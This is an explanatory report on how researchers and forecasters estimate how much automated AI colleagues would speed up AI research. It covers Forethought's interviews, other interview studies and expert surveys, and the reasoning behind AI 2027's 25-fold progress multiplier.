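# Asking AI researchers how much faster research would go with automated colleagues

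## What researchers are asked to imagine, and what a progress multiplier measures

AI systems do a growing share of the research and development (R&D) that AI companies use to improve their models. Forecasters want to know how fast AI would improve if it did nearly all of this work, so they have posed a hypothetical to the people who do it now. They ask how much sooner the work would get done if the company gained many AI copies of its staff, each far faster than a human. In the interview script for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), every employee has 30 copies, each working 30 times as fast. Respondents usually answer with a factor, which forecasters use to estimate a *progress multiplier*, the number of weeks of unaided research that equal one week of research with AI.

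Forecasters need the progress multiplier because of a possible feedback loop, in which an AI that can do AI research helps build a better AI, which then does the research even better. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, weigh this loop against an opposing effect: researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more effort. Whether progress keeps accelerating or slows down depends on which effect is stronger, and that depends largely on how much research the AI workers add.

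Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) use a progress multiplier to forecast how fast AI would improve in *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario about a fictional leading AI company. They first guess how long human researchers would need, without AI help, to get from one level of AI to the next. Then they shorten that time by the multiplier, which rises as the AI improves. For one step, their median guess is four years of human work, with a 15% chance that the step takes no time. A constant multiplier of 2 would shorten four years to two, and a constant multiplier of 20 would shorten them to about ten weeks.

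No company has yet employed such a workforce, so nobody can look up the answer. Most of the available data comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) object in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that these tasks mostly cover software engineering and neglect other parts of research, such as generating and ranking ideas. It is also unclear how well a high score predicts performance in a real company, where people have to fit the tool into their work.

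Progress is also hard to measure. Eth and Davidson give the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI made by training an existing model, GPT-3.5, to hold useful conversations and giving it a simple interface. They ask how to quantify that improvement.

Company records are of limited help. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had unusually deep access to Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings. Even so, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) names the assessment as the biggest single reason the AI 2027 team brought its forecasts forward. But the assessment covers only the help that one company gets from AI today, while the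 thought experiment involves a workforce hundreds of times larger than any company's.

### The research loop

Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, and they described their work as a loop. They choose a hypothesis, design and code an experiment to test it, run the experiment, and interpret the result, which leads to the next hypothesis. Choosing the hypothesis is vital but seems to take little of their time, while coding and debugging take a great deal, even for senior researchers.

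Kokotajlo and Lifland sketch a month of research inside an AI company. Most of the computing power ("compute") goes to one big training run. Teams share the rest, and each does about one small training run a week, with even smaller runs in between to catch bugs. While one team writes code, the chips run another team's experiment. The chips are therefore rarely idle, and a team that codes much faster may just join the queue for them sooner.

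Faster labor shortens every step of the loop except running the experiment. Suppose a project takes 20 days: two to choose the experiment, eight to code it, eight to run it and two to interpret the result. An AI that codes 30 times as fast cuts the coding to a few hours, but the project still takes a little over 12 days, a speedup of about 1.6. If AI workers do all the human steps 30 times as fast, the project takes 8.4 days, a speedup of 2.4, and even faster workers couldn't bring it below the eight days needed to run the experiment.

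Kokotajlo and Lifland think it is a mistake to read this as a ceiling on progress, an argument known as Amdahl's law, because the steps of the loop can change in quality as well as in speed. They imagine an AI that is superb at choosing experiments but no help in carrying them out. Even if carrying them out had taken half of researchers' time, progress could more than double, because each experiment would be more informative. In the 20-day project, AI workers who picked experiments three times as informative would raise progress per day about sevenfold, even though the chips would still run for eight days. The arithmetic shows only that progress depends on more than how long a project takes, and it is disputed how much better the choice of experiments could get.

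### The progress multiplier

Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore define their AI R&D progress multiplier by progress. It is the number of weeks a leading AI company would need, without AIs from after 2024, to improve its algorithms as much as it would in one week with all the AI help it wants. If the company would need five weeks, the multiplier is 5. The modest help that older tools gave counts as part of the baseline.

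"Progress" here is software progress, which means getting more capability from the same compute through better algorithms and data. Neither version of the company is allowed to scale up much, and the appendix suggests letting the largest training run grow by at most about 1%. Kokotajlo and Lifland focus on software because its feedback is quick. A company can use a better algorithm almost immediately, but a better chip takes a long time to produce in quantity.

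Kokotajlo and Lifland set rules for the comparison, which they admit are inelegant. A company that studies AI can't do without AI altogether, so in the no-AI version it may still use AIs as the subjects of experiments or to generate training data, but not to choose or code experiments or to improve the training process. Its human staff and compute in that version keep growing along their past trends. So if a company automates its research and stops hiring, its multiplier still compares it with a version that has the larger staff it would otherwise have had.

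A company with abundant AI labor would pursue different research from one without, so deciding whether the two have gone "equally far" requires a judgment about how to compare different kinds of progress on one scale. AIs may also eventually discover things that unaided humans never would, in which case N has no finite value. Kokotajlo and Lifland say they are unsure how to handle that case, but it matters little for the multipliers that researchers have tried to estimate so far.

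### From a faster task to faster AI progress

"How much faster would the work go?" can refer to time on a task, labor productivity, software progress or overall AI progress. Respondents don't always say which they mean, and the figures can differ widely.

If an engineer used to need eight hours to write a piece of code and now needs one, her speed uplift on that task is 8. Her value uplift, the rise in what her whole week's work is worth, is almost certainly smaller, because she also has meetings, plans and results to think about, and because she will now do tasks she would never have bothered to do by hand. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, gives examples from his own office, such as redoing a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. AI may speed up such a task twentyfold, but the task adds little value. Epoch AI, a research institute, faced the same problem when it used language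 models to estimate how long engineers' contributions to OpenAI's Codex, a coding tool, would have taken without AI. It treats those estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less, or built something else.

Software progress usually rises less than labor productivity, because experiments also need compute, and AI workers don't add any. Overall AI progress rises even less, because it includes gains from training with more compute, which don't speed up when staff become more productive. Eth and Davidson note, for example, that GPT-3 was far more capable than GPT-2 but was basically a scaled-up version of it. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to software and one-third to training compute. With that split,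 doubling the pace of software progress would make overall progress about 1.67 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland put the split at roughly half and half, which would make it 1.5 times as fast. Greenblatt's best guess is that if staff worked four times as fast, software progress would be about 2.15 times as fast and overall progress about 1.75 times as fast.

For this reason, a small multiplier for overall progress can mean a more dramatic change than a large one for productivity. Lifland and colleagues call a 1.7-fold acceleration of overall progress a much bigger deal than employees who are 1.7 times as productive. Anthropic's safety policy also defines its threshold for dramatic acceleration in terms of overall progress. For the threshold to be met, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company must observe or expect progress at twice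 the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI must be a plausible cause, as opposed to growth in compute or other inputs.

Forethought's interview script asks about more than one of these quantities. Interviewees first estimate how long one of their past projects would have taken, and later how the pace of capabilities progress at leading companies would change if compute kept growing as usual. The second answer is about overall progress, so readers have to convert it into software progress to get AI 2027's multiplier.

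### Four notions of uplift

Even within labor productivity, the claim "AI makes our staff X times more productive" can mean several things. Greenblatt wrote his essay after Anthropic published a productivity figure for its model Mythos Preview without making clear what the figure measured. He distinguishes four notions of uplift.

An invented example shows how much they can differ. A team of ten researchers spends a week working with AI. The AI codes and analyses a batch of experiments, and also builds a web page for monitoring them.

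| Notion | Question | Answer for this team |
|---|---|---|
| Serial labor acceleration | Without AI, how many times faster would everyone have to work, at everything from coding to meetings, to be as productive? | 1.5 |
| Parallel labor acceleration | Without AI, how many times larger would the staff have to be, with the same mix of skills and knowledge? | 2 |
| Current work acceleration | How many times longer would this same week's work have taken without AI? | 4 |
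| Fraction of work done by AI | What share of the work, for instance of the lines of code, came from AI? | 90% |

The team would have needed four weeks to do all of this by hand. But without AI it would have skipped the web page, run fewer, more carefully chosen experiments, and produced something just as valuable in a week and a half. That accounts for the gap between 4 and 1.5.

Matching the week's progress takes ten extra people, but only a 50% increase in working speed. New colleagues can take on more experiments, but they can't begin the second step of a project before someone has finished the first. In an essay on the limits of parallel work, Epoch AI gives the example of a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. The factory can't do this in ten minutes, however many engineers it adds, because people must identify improvements, build them and test them, probably over several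 rounds. A twofold parallel acceleration is therefore worth less than a twofold serial one, and Greenblatt thinks the difference is large.

The 90% figure for the share of code written by AI is the easiest to collect but the hardest to interpret. A team whose humans write only a tenth of the code is not necessarily ten times as productive, because people still spend hours working out what to tell the AI, and line counts don't include those hours. Greenblatt considers serial labor acceleration among the most useful quantities to track at AI companies, but sees no easy way to derive it from the share of work that AI does.

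### How good the imagined colleagues are

An estimate also depends on what the AI workers can do, and AI 2027 defines two levels of ability. A *superhuman coder* does the coding part of AI research. With 5% of its compute, the company could run 30 times as many of these agents as it has human researchers, and each would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The agents must also match other top engineers in those engineers' specialties. They don't have to be good at deciding what to test, so in the main version of the story elite human scientists direct large teams of them.

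A *superhuman AI researcher* meets the same requirements for number and speed in everything the best human researcher does, including *research taste*, the skill of choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. In both definitions, Kokotajlo and Lifland apply the factor of 30 to labor and exclude time spent waiting for experiments, so neither definition determines the progress multiplier. A superhuman AI researcher is also more capable than the copies in Forethought's scenario, which are only as able as the employees they replace.

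The definitions have since shifted. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the successor to the original forecast, uses an "Automated Coder" that can replace a company's whole coding staff. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, described this as the point where the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. The older superhuman coder is a somewhat stronger system. Lifland and colleagues describe the superhuman AI researcher similarly, as roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. This test doesn't specify the number of copies or their speed, so forecasts from April 2025 and November 2026 that use the same name don't refer to exactly the same system.

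## Interviews with AI researchers about a fully automated company

In March 2024, Jared Leibowich, Nikola Jurkovic and Tom Davidson presented the thought experiment to five AI researchers, all current or former employees of leading AI companies. The research group Forethought published the results a year later. The study is small, but it includes numerical estimates for full automation, and Kokotajlo and Lifland drew on it when they estimated AI 2027's multiplier.

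The imagined company has 30 copies of each employee, all working 30 times as fast. This gives it 900 times as much thinking labor as before, though none of its workers is smarter. The copies can do anything the original employees could do with a computer and the internet.

The interviewers set the rules that compute for experiments and training keeps growing at its recent pace, and that the copies run on extra compute of their own. So, unlike a real company, this one never has to choose between running another copy and running another experiment. It can also move copies between jobs.

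### The interview

The interviewers first asked each interviewee for a big project from their own past, ideally one that improved AI capabilities and took at least a month. They then asked how long it would take in the automated company and what would stop it from going faster. Whenever an interviewee named a bottleneck, the interviewers asked whether abundant labor could overcome it, and then whether there were other bottlenecks.

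Next, the interviewers asked what the AI workers could add besides speed. One interviewee expected well-tested, well-documented code and a log of why the team ran each experiment and what they learned. The log wouldn't shorten the current project, but it could save time on later ones.

Interviewees then considered how much AI capabilities across the whole field would ordinarily improve over the next 3, 10 and 30 years, and estimated how long the same improvement would take with the AI workers. Finally, the interviewers went through possible ways around a shortage of compute, such as bug-free experiments, and asked how much each would help.

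### The answers as multipliers

Dividing the ordinary time by the time with AI workers gives a multiplier for each answer.

| Researcher | Speedup of own project | Estimate for the field | Multiplier for the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 3 years of progress in 2 years | 1.5 |
| | | 10 years in 4 or 5 | 2 to 2.5 |
| | | 30 years in 10 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 | 5 years in 18 months | 3.3 |
| 3 | 8 to 11, possibly far more | 60 years in 3 | 20 |
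| 4 | 10 | 3 years in 0.3 years | 10 |
| | | 10 years in 3 or 4 | 2.5 to 3.3 |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 years in 1 year | 3 |
| | | 10 years in 1 or 2 | 5 to 10 |

Forethought summarises these answers as progress "between 2 and 20 times faster", but the lowest answer was 1.5, and the top of the range comes from one person. If each researcher counts once, the median answer is 3.3, whether we use the shortest or the longest span each discussed. A median of five answers is weak, but it describes the group better than the range does.

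All the multipliers are much smaller than the 900-fold increase in labor. Even Researcher 3, whose estimate was by far the highest, expected only 20 times the progress. For a single project that had taken eight months, Researcher 3 gave a deliberately conservative estimate of three or four weeks, but also saw a chance that it would take only two to seven days, a speedup of between 35 and 120 times.

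These multipliers are for overall AI progress, so the multipliers for software progress are higher. In Researcher 3's answer, companies make 60 years of progress with only three years of growth in compute, so better software has to supply the rest. With Greenblatt's split of two-thirds software and one-third compute, an overall multiplier of 3 requires a software multiplier of 4, because 1/3 + (2/3 × 4) = 3. Overall multipliers of 10 and 20 require software multipliers of 14.5 and 29.5. With Kokotajlo and Lifland's even split, the three software multipliers are 5, 19 and 39. Neither split is likely to hold for 60 years' worth of progress, so the conversion is most reliable for the short spans.

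Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* gives a later estimate for software progress alone. It puts the initial speedup at 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8, based partly on surveys of researchers.

### Why the time span matters

Three of the five researchers gave speedup multipliers for more than one span of progress. Researcher 1's doubled from 1.5 over three years of progress to 3 over thirty, and Researcher 5's rose from 3 to between 5 and 10. Researcher 4's fell from 10 over three years to about 3 over ten.

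Splitting each answer into stages shows a sharper change in pace. Researcher 4 expected the AI workers to make the first three years' worth of progress in under four months, and the next seven years' worth in roughly three years, only two to two and a half times the ordinary pace. Researcher 1 expected the speedup to grow instead, from 1.5 times the ordinary pace for the first three years' worth to between three and four times for the last twenty years' worth.

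Forethought reports two reasons that would explain such a split, but doesn't say which of the five interviewees gave them. One thought the AI workers would use up the easiest improvements first, after which better algorithms would yield less and less unless compute grew too. Research would then start fast and slow down, as in Researcher 4's answers. Another thought the field would probably go through a paradigm shift within three to ten years, comparable to the discovery of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Abundant labor would greatly speed up the exploratory work that such a shift rewards, so the multiplier would rise over time.

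Quoting one number from the study is risky because the ranking of the researchers' multipliers changes with the span of progress considered. Among Researchers 1, 4 and 5, Researcher 4 has the highest multiplier over three years of progress and Researcher 1 the lowest. Over ten years, Researcher 5 has the highest, and Researchers 1 and 4 nearly agree. A forecaster estimating the speed of the first few months of automated research needs the short-span answers, which range from 1.5 to 10.

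The figures are also rough. Researcher 5 said ten years of progress might take one year, but also gave one year for three years of progress. Taken literally, this means the additional seven years of progress would take no time. Researcher 4 volunteered that the estimates had "very wide bars".

### Experiments as the main limit

Most of the five researchers said the main limit on progress was how long experiments take to run. One said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute in 2024, so more workers wouldn't speed up research enormously.

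Another researcher had many ideas for the AI workers to pursue. They could adjust the model's architecture, choose its training data better, or improve the optimizer, the procedure that updates the model as it learns. They could also extend mixed-precision training, which saves compute by using less precise numbers for part of the calculation. But somebody has to test each idea, and all the tests draw on the same supply of chips.

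Some research depends on data from the physical world. One interviewee gave the examples of robotics, protein folding and the control of fusion reactors, where this data would arrive extremely slowly compared with the speed of the automated workers. The workers might then be most useful for designing laboratories that deliver results faster, which is hardly AI research.

Two years later there was still little direct evidence on how much these limits would slow research. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) call the evidence on compute mixed and know of no direct evidence on how much slow processes, such as training runs that can take three months or more, would hold progress back. Companies can shorten the wait by repeatedly improving an existing model after its main training run, or by finding ways to train a model of the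 same quality with less compute, but nobody knows how far either approach can be taken.

### Ways round the limit

The five agreed much less about how well AI workers could make up for scarce compute. The table gives their estimates as multipliers, or in words where they gave no number. The columns on bugs, design and smaller experiments apply only to the experimental part of a project, so a 2 there doesn't mean the whole project takes half as long. The allocation numbers apply to the whole project.

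| Researcher | No bugs | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments where possible | Better allocation of people and compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.05 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.5 to 2 | Less than from fixing bugs | More than from fixing bugs | About the same as from fixing bugs |
| 3 | 2 to 5 | 2 to 4 | 10 | 10 to 100 |
| 4 | 2 to 5 | 2 to 5 | "Massively speeds things up" | Very little |
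| 5 | 1.05 | 1.1 to 1.15 | 1.15 to 1.2 | 1.05 |

The estimates for bugs depend partly on what counts as a bug. Coding errors are especially common in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error. They waste little time in the largest experiments, because researchers usually try the code at a smaller scale first. In a wider sense, an experiment also has a bug if its designer was confused about the question and only sees from the results that the experiment was misguided. One interviewee thought avoiding those mistakes would be a significant gain. Fixing bugs would not shorten the time an experiment needs to run once the code works.

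Interviewees disagreed about how much AI workers could improve on human researchers' experiment design. One thought there was little room for improvement, since many people are already good at choosing experiments, results are noisy, and past experiments are only a limited guide to new ones. According to one quotation, near-optimal design "isn't that much better than what competent researchers already do". Others saw more room because AI workers could read the entire research literature, which no human can, and share ideas quickly. One interviewee suspected that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, in which case a company would gain a lot by running more of those few. The AI workers are no more talented than the staff they replace, so any improvement in experiment design has to come from having more time to think and reading more.

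The most obvious way to deal with a shortage of compute is to run small experiments. Researchers already run many of them, and writing the code usually takes longer than running it, so fast AI coders could run many more. But a result at small scale may not hold at large scale. One interviewee gave the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2. If researchers had tested the method only on the smaller models, they might have dropped it. AI workers could reduce this problem by picking the smallest scale at which a test is still informative.

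According to Chan, Winter and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone could not set off an intelligence explosion if experiments need to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Whether experiments need to grow this way is unclear. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scales, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and more research might improve the extrapolation. Researcher 1's 5% and Researcher 3's tenfold gain are, in effect, opposite guesses about how well such extrapolation would work.

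Interviewees disagreed most about allocation. One expected little from it because companies already use their chips very efficiently, especially for large experiments. One who expected a lot was thinking about the whole organisation. In human companies, some teams work on things of doubtful value and executives can't keep track of everything. AI workers might coordinate better, perhaps because many would be copies of one model. But this interviewee also suspected that most progress comes from a few exceptional experiments, which companies manage to run despite these problems. Another warned that a huge workforce could slow itself down, with workers constantly reviewing each other's code, just as adding engineers sometimes slows human projects.

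The interviewers also asked about work that needs little compute. One suggestion was *scaffolding*, the software and instructions around a model that let it use tools or work in steps. Another was fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model with a small amount of further training. One interviewee said that a shortage of talent limits fine-tuning more than a shortage of compute, so AI workers could produce many more specialised models. A more radical idea was to have the workers write training data. The company would organise them into a bureaucracy that solves problems better than any one of them could, then train the next model to imitate its output. In Forethought's scenario the workers come with their own compute, so this approach appears to need less compute than it would in practice.

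### Limits of the study

The interviewers found all five researchers through their own professional networks and consider the answers most representative of researchers who expect relatively quick AI progress over the next decade. This may push the multipliers up, but it is hard to say by how much, since someone can expect fast progress from growing compute and still think extra labor would add little.

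Interviewees also noticed that the scenario is artificial in several ways. AI workers would probably be much better than people at some tasks and worse at others, instead of matching each employee exactly. A company with so much labor would use some of it to design chips or earn money to buy them, which would break the rule that compute grows as usual. Some work, such as expanding data centers or meeting investors, might stay with humans. And a company might not put most of its AI workers on AI research.

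More compute would raise the multiplier, while leftover human work would lower it. The five people also had to imagine the entire change from the vantage point of early 2024, when AI could help with parts of AI research but could not outperform human experts on eight-hour coding tasks.

### What passing existing tests would mean

Researchers can more easily imagine an AI that does a specific part of their job. In his 2024 interviews for Epoch AI, Owen described two tests to eight researchers and asked how much of their work an AI could do if it passed them. His group was broader than Forethought's. Three worked or had recently worked at large industry labs, two on open-source projects and one at a start-up, and two were graduate students.

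In one test, the AI is given a working language model and its code. It has to replace the model's attention mechanism, which relates each word to the others, with a version that uses less computation by skipping most of the comparisons. It then has to train the model further and measure how well the model performs. In the other test, the AI has to fix a program in which operations on the graphics chip interfere with one another.

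Six of the eight researchers thought that AI able to do at least one of these kinds of work would have a substantial effect, such as automating at least half of their current hours. The full report, *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), gives the answers for each test. Five researchers expected a large effect from an AI that could implement and run well-defined experiments. One of them, who had spent at least a month programming different versions of the same attention mechanism, said it would automate 60% of the job. Three expected little effect, and one of them put the saving at "hours or days in a multi-month project". For debugging, six expected a meaningful speedup, though most were reluctant to put a number on it.

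If AI instantly did the work that fills 60% of someone's hours, and the other 40% took as long as before, that person would finish the same work 2.5 times as fast. Automating half the hours would double the speed. These are upper bounds on the labor speedup for that work, and they exclude the time experiments take to run. The effect on research may still be larger or smaller. One participant stressed that hours are a poor guide because automation might matter far more for some projects than for others.

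The sceptics mostly doubted that the tests covered the hard part of the work. One pointed out that the worst bugs produce no error message, only results that are mathematically wrong. The same participant thought that writing the code for a new idea forces researchers to notice every decision they make, and that researchers who hand over the programming lose this knowledge, which they need when something goes wrong. The two people with the most pessimistic forecasts were also sceptical about the tests. They thought the same improvement in AI would be less useful than the others did, though they didn't necessarily expect AI to improve more slowly.

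Another participant distinguished between AI that assists a researcher and AI that replaces one. They thought an assistant would make a researcher at most 20–50% more productive, and considered even that optimistic. They said replacement could bring a sudden and much larger acceleration. Forethought asked its interviewees only about replacement, which is one reason their figures are so much higher.

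Three participants in Owen's study also raised compute as an obstacle, but unlike Forethought's interviewees, they worried about the compute needed to run the AI workers, which a company might prefer to spend on experiments or larger models. Under Forethought's rules, the workers have their own compute, so this problem doesn't arise.

AI has since reached roughly the level Owen asked his participants to imagine. In September 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues wrote that the best systems complete AI research tasks that take experts hours to days. They added that OpenAI's GPT-6 still failed some of the company's research debugging tasks, which experienced people could solve in hours or days. Those failures fit the sceptics' point about hard bugs, but they don't show how much faster research goes when AI handles the rest of the work.

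### The chance of a threefold acceleration

In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert prediction, ran a pilot survey of 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in general forecasting. The two organizations asked them for the probability of an acceleration of at least threefold, defined in terms of *effective compute*.

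Effective compute combines bigger training runs and better algorithms in one measure. The increase between two models is how many times more compute a team would have needed to match the newer model using the older model's algorithms, given about three months to adapt them. If the newer model used twice the compute, and its algorithms needed half as much compute for the same performance, effective compute rose fourfold. Comparing the performance of very different models takes judgment, so the definition relies on a hypothetical panel of experts who assess the models' relative economic value.

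A threefold acceleration means that effective compute grows by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The experts gave this a median probability of 20%, and the superforecasters gave it 8%. Both groups thought a big acceleration in physical compute was unlikely, and that improvements made after a model's main training run were the most likely to speed up.

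This can be reconciled with the Forethought interviews, in which four of the five researchers gave a multiplier of at least 3 for the shortest span they discussed. Those researchers assumed full automation, while the forecasters also had to judge whether anything like it would arrive in time. The deadline is tight because the last two-year period that counts covers 2027 and 2028. If progress in 2027 matched the 2018–2024 pace, 2028 would need five years' worth of progress at that pace.

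The conditional questions come closer to Forethought's scenario. When asked to suppose that evaluations showed AI outperforming human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the superforecasters raised their median to 18%, while the experts' median hardly moved, to 20.5%. When asked to suppose instead that a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the surveyed experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, though some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. The experts, at least, evidently think that an AI could outperform researchers on month-long projects and still be some way from being able to replace them.

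The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the medians of 20% and 8% as evidence that experts disagree about whether automation could dramatically accelerate progress. The medians are weak evidence for that, and METR calls the results only suggestive because the sample was small and participants' answers differed by several orders of magnitude on several questions. The eight experts were also not representative of AI researchers. Five had a relevant advanced degree or experience of machine-learning research, and all had some experience of forecasting AI.

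Forecasters of this kind may also expect too little. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a larger panel about indicators of progress in AI research, though not about a multiplier. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score on a set of very hard programming problems to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A panel whose forecast for this benchmark was five years too late may also expect automated researchers too late, although predicting a benchmark score is different from predicting how research speeds up.

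### Larger groups, fewer numbers

The largest of these interview studies, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), covers 25 researchers. About one in seven of the 182 people invited agreed to talk, and the interviews took place in August and September 2025. Eleven participants worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the other five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits. The interviewers asked open questions, such as how AI would change the rate of AI progress and whether that change would reinforce itself, but they didn't ask anyone for a multiplier.

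Compute came up here too, as a possible constraint in 11 of the 25 interviews, compared with 5 for data. This supports Forethought's main finding in a larger and more varied group. Some participants saw the shortage of compute as an engineering problem that companies could overcome by building more, while others saw it as a physical barrier to explosive growth. One company researcher instead emphasised human time, a constraint that would "drop out" once models could judge their own answers. Forethought's scenario already removes that constraint, which may be why its interviewees talked so much about compute.

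Fifteen participants distinguished between coming up with ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected the former to be harder to automate. Two thought the difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can easily produce ideas in bulk. In the 30-copies scenario, the AI workers have this kind of skill from the start.

Most researchers at the leading companies saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company staff said they had repeatedly watched their models exceed expectations. Others replied that people who already believe in automated AI research choose to work at these companies, and that the companies have a financial interest in exaggerating. Either way, Forethought recruited only from the group that Field and colleagues found more receptive to explosive growth. A similar study with academics might well produce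 lower multipliers.

The categories are less firm than the counts suggest, because Field developed the themes alone and an AI model sorted the participants into camps for some of the comparisons. In *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, a later account of the same interviews, Field (2026) locates the dispute in the word "recursive". The interviewees accepted that AI can improve AI development but disagreed about whether the improvements would compound, and 16 of the 25 expressed some doubt that they would.

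A workshop in July 2025 tried to find out why such disagreements persist. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, brought together AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts for a day and a half. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report that participants often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation would unfold. They describe four:

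- **Explosion:** AI raises research productivity by perhaps 20% at first, then tenfold, a hundredfold and a thousandfold, as each improvement helps to remove the next bottleneck.
- **Fizzle:** AI automates more and more of the work, but each round of research yields too little to keep the process going, and capabilities level off.
- **Amdahl's law:** AI speeds up some tasks, such as coding, but can't do others, such as devising new research programs, and those hold back the whole.
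- **Expanding pie:** progress may be very fast, but it keeps creating new kinds of work that only humans can do.

Forethought's interviewers told the five researchers that the copies could do everything the staff could do, which ruled out human-only tasks, one of the four possibilities. That left explosion, fizzle or something in between, and the researchers were split. Researcher 4's fast start and slowdown looks more like a fizzle, while the rising multipliers of Researchers 1 and 5 look more like compounding growth. Someone who believes in the expanding pie could accept all the researchers' numbers and still reject them as a forecast, because they think such a company will never exist.

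The workshop reached no consensus on whether progress was more likely to accelerate or to plateau. Toner and colleagues also doubt that new data will settle the matter in advance, because each side can explain away the evidence against it. If AI struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, people who expect slow progress can attribute this to a lack of general intelligence, while those who expect fast progress can blame clumsy software that will soon improve. If AI automates a growing share of research tasks, those who expect fast progress will expect the rest to follow, while sceptics will reply that the easy tasks went first. Toner and colleagues still want companies to share more information about how AI is changing their research. They list the impressions of researchers at AI companies as a useful indicator, but warn that such impressions are sometimes misleading.

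## How AI 2027 turned polls and interviews into a 25-fold multiplier

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland settled on a progress multiplier of 25 for the superhuman AI researcher, an AI that does all of the best researcher's work 30 times faster and in large numbers. At that rate, a week of software research with such an AI would equal about six months without AI. They estimated the multiplier in three ways.

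| Method | Multiplier | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply guesses about each source of speedup | 417 | 130 to 1,900 |
| Start from polls about compute and staff quality | 26 | 8 to 139 |
| Adjust the answers from Forethought's interviews | 24 | 5 to 112 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland thought 417 was too high and trusted the two lower figures, partly because those were so close to each other. But they drew the evidence for both mostly from a few people and filled the gaps with their own judgments, some of which change the answer by a factor of two.

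### Three small polls

Two of the polls were about compute. On Twitter, 185 people estimated how much faster their research would go with ten times as much compute. Of these, 25.6% expected to be less than 20% faster, and 36.8% expected to more than double their speed. The median answer was somewhat less than a doubling.

Six AI safety researchers answered the same question on Slack, and their median estimate was that ten times the compute would make them only 18% faster. With a tenth of their compute, they estimated they would work at 0.2 to 1 times their usual pace, with a median of 0.6. One person gave two answers, no slowdown for theoretical research and half speed for empirical research, and Kokotajlo and Lifland counted both. AI companies mostly do empirical research, and without the theory answer the median falls to 0.5.

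The third poll was about staff quality. Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there than if everyone were as good as the median person. Eight people answered, and their median estimate was 6.25 times as fast. For research taste alone, without engineering skill, the median was 3.25. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed 4 before they saw the answers.

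AI 2027 calls the compute polls informal and unscientific, but better than nothing. That seems fair, since many researchers have had to make do with fewer chips than they wanted and so have some basis for an answer about compute. The staff question is harder because nobody has worked at a company where everyone is as good as the best researcher. Friends of two forecasters who expect fast AI progress are also not a random sample.

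### The superhuman coder and the estimate of 417

The estimate of 417 builds on an earlier one for the superhuman coder, which automates coding but leaves most decisions about experiments to people. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that coding would go about 100 times as fast. The definition of a superhuman coder already requires a factor of 30, and the AI coders are also far more numerous than human coders and all as good as the best one. Experiments and discussions would still take time, so Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed how much the extra coding could help the company get more from its compute.

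They then made a similar list for the superhuman AI researcher, covering only the gains beyond those of the coder.

| Source of speedup | With superhuman coders | Further gain with superhuman AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrating compute on the most urgent project | 1.5 to 3 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Running smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Wasting less compute, for example by catching bugs and stopping failed runs early | 1.2 to 2 | 1.5 to 3 |
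| Running more elaborate experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Blind spots that all the copies share | 0.8 to 1 | 0.3 to 1 |
| Better research taste from more thinking | – | 2 to 8 |
| Better research taste from better thinking | – | 1.5 to 5 |

Superhuman coders would let a team make better use of concentrated compute. Suppose a company's best team has a fifth of the chips. Giving it all of them today might make it only 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would sit idle while people wrote code. With superhuman coders, the next experiment would be ready almost at once, so the team could go about five times as fast. But the company would run no more experiments than before. It gains only if the favored project is worth more than the ones that have to wait, so the factor for concentrating compute is mostly a guess about how much research projects differ in value.

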